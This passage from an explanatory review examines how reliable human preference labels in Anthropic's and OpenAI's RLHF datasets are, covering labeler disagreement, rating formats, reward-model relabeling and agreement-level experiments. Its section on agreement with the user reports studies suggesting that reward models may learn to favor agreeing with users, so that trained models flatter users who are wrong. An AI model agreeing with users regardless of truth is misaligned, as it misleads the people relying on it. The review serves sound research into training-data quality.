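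Yeh and colleagues attributed 37% of the relabelers' disagreements to different thresholds for the same flaw, 29% to different criteria, and 28% to subjective requests with too little context. Almost all the disagreements were therefore about the standard for judging responses.

Their main example of a plain labeling mistake is less clear-cut than they present it. A user who has been asking for date ideas says that board games are a great idea and adds, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen response stays with board games and offers to invent one, while the rejected response suggests other things to do, such as dancing and hiking. The researchers misquote the user as asking for "other activities", which makes the rejected response clearly better, but "others" in the actual prompt could mean other board games. The label still looks wrong, because the chosen response doesn't recommend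 any particular game.

People can agree very well about this dataset when asked a different question. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers identified the human values expressed in 6,501 of Anthropic's preferences, using a list of values they had studied together. On 200 items that all five coded separately, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They weren't choosing the better response, so this figure doesn't show whether the labels were right. It does suggest that much of the usual disagreement comes from judging which response is better, rather than from difficulty understanding the text.

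### Changing the question or the screen

The same person might also label a comparison differently a second time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to testing this on 720 of Anthropic's comparisons. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and had two of them judge each comparison. Each person judged it twice, at different times and in a different order, once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better response or saying that neither was better.

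| Verdicts compared | Same verdict | Opposite responses | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, separate ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, direct choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, ratings against choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

People who switched formats gave the same verdict 60% of the time, barely more often than two different people who made direct choices. Most of the changes were between a preference and a tie, but in 12% of cases the person chose the other response.

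In the full data, people agreed with themselves across formats slightly more than they agreed with each other within a format, as the table shows. The paper describes the opposite, which was true only after the researchers removed the items on which two people's scores were furthest apart. Removing those items was bound to make people appear to agree with each other more.

This is evidence that the labels are unstable, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Since nobody repeated the same format, the design can't separate the effect of the format from people changing their minds. The result still weakens the common assumption that direct choices are more reliable than ratings. It also complicates any plan to discard ambiguous items, because the items that caused the largest disagreements in one format had only about a 25% overlap with those in the other.

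Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the same items. The models tended to agree with one another more than people did. They matched people moderately well on which response was better, but poorly on how much better it was. The researchers warn that the models' consistency may come from a shared bias.

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), a small study at Google, tested a new labeling screen, though not on OpenAI's summarization data. Six trained staff judged new summaries of web articles, and the new screen let them highlight a word everywhere it appeared in an article and its summaries. Average chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 judgments.

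The layout may not have caused the change in agreement. The staff picked the best of five summaries on the old screen, but ranked as many of the best as they wished on the new one. They had also used the old screen for six months. All six called the highlighting useful, although one never used it. The study shows only that agreement can shift when the task and the tools change together.

Ghafouri and colleagues reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness by removing inconsistent labelers. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, rather than Anthropic's or OpenAI's data. They compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The more consistent half of the labelers gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent people from small groups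 moved some prompts above the threshold for "harmful".

The 18.6% is not an error rate either, since someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent even if those ratings are wrong. People who give mostly high ratings also have less room to vary, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items needed for this kind of test.

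### Labels that reward models reject

Wang and colleagues looked for mislabeled comparisons without collecting new human labels. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each time in a different random order, and averaged the gap between the scores for the chosen and rejected responses. In about 25% of the training comparisons, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

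To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the original ones in 16% of the 500 comparisons where the reward models most strongly contradicted the original label, and in 96% of the 500 where they most strongly supported it. Where the models had almost no preference, the match rate was 54%. New reward models trained on only the most contradicted labels did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved them.

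This is good evidence that the most contradicted labels differ from what most labelers would have chosen. Many of them were probably slips. But the ten reward models all learned from the same labelers, so they can only flag choices that differ from the labelers' usual ones. If most labelers preferred responses with dead links, this method would flag a careful labeler's correct decision to reject one, and reversing that label would introduce an error. GPT-4 is a partly independent check, but it may also favor confident detail, and the researchers used it to clean the validation set for their experiments.

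The 25% figure is also unsurprising because Anthropic's reward models mispredicted more than a quarter of held-out labels. Comparisons between responses of similar quality could alone account for many of those errors.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar exercise, in which a reward model trained on all the original labels contradicted 25% of them in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in OpenAI's summarization dataset. The researchers reversed these labels and treated the revised datasets as the ground truth. Models trained on the revised datasets improved more than models trained on the originals, which the researchers took as a sign that they had corrected more labels than they had spoiled. They may be right, but reversing unusual labels also makes a dataset more uniform, and a model can learn more easily from uniform labels whether or not they are correct.

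### Agreement with the user

Errors that labelers share won't show up as unusual labels, but they may show up as patterns across thousands of choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such patterns in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the labelers' choices:

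$$P(\text{labeler prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if both have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much labelers favored that feature when the other features were equal.

Using only these 23 features, the model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

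A preference for responses that match the user's beliefs is a mistake only when the user is wrong. In this analysis, Sharma and colleagues did not separate those cases from the ones in which the user was right, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade 18,060 of Anthropic's comparisons in which the user made a claim. The model graded whether the claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. In tests, its judgments matched the human verdict about 92% of the time.

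The chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, so labelers favored agreement mostly where it was appropriate. The 14.7-point gap for contested moral questions is harder to interpret, because a labeler who favors one side of a real controversy hasn't made a factual error.

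Of the large studies of this dataset, this one comes closest to using a standard outside the labelers' own preferences, although a language model applied it. It weakens the case that Anthropic's labelers generally rewarded flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that even when labels are correct, a reward model may learn to favor agreement itself if most users in the data are right. A policy trained against that model may then agree with users who are wrong.

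### Low-agreement comparisons in the summarization data

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested whether comparisons on which labelers disagree are worth using. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the part of OpenAI's summarization data that had more than one label per comparison. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels similar to the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons.

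The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement. The lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. The researchers then used the reward models to train a small summarization model. The set with a range of agreement levels again gave the best results on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries, and the lowest-agreement set again gave the worst.

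The low-agreement labels were not necessarily wrong. In one of these comparisons, 22 labelers split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a post about a road trip. Any single label for that pair is close to random, so a reward model trained only on such pairs has little to learn. Gooding and Mansoor attribute low agreement largely to small differences in quality. They argue that a model trained only on easy comparisons may pick up superficial signs of a good summary, and that models learn finer distinctions from harder ones.

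This result gives developers a reason not to discard every comparison that divides labelers. OpenAI's researchers had similarly found that their reward model got worse when they removed their less confident labels. But the new result doesn't show that developers need to balance agreement levels carefully, because the random sample had nearly the same mix as the deliberately spread one and also did well.

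Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, including ratings of factual consistency with the article. The table shows the correlations for the most accurate version of each model, meaning the one that best predicted labelers' choices.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
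| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model that best predicted labelers' choices was much worse at tracking factual consistency than the model trained on the highest-agreement comparisons, possibly because labelers agree readily about plain factual errors but disagree about what a summary should emphasize. The highest-agreement set would then contain more information about factual accuracy. The correlations are not very stable, since an earlier version of the spread model scored 0.22 on factual consistency instead of 0.35. Even so, a developer who chose among these reward models by their accuracy in predicting labelers' choices would have picked one of the weaker models at tracking factual consistency.
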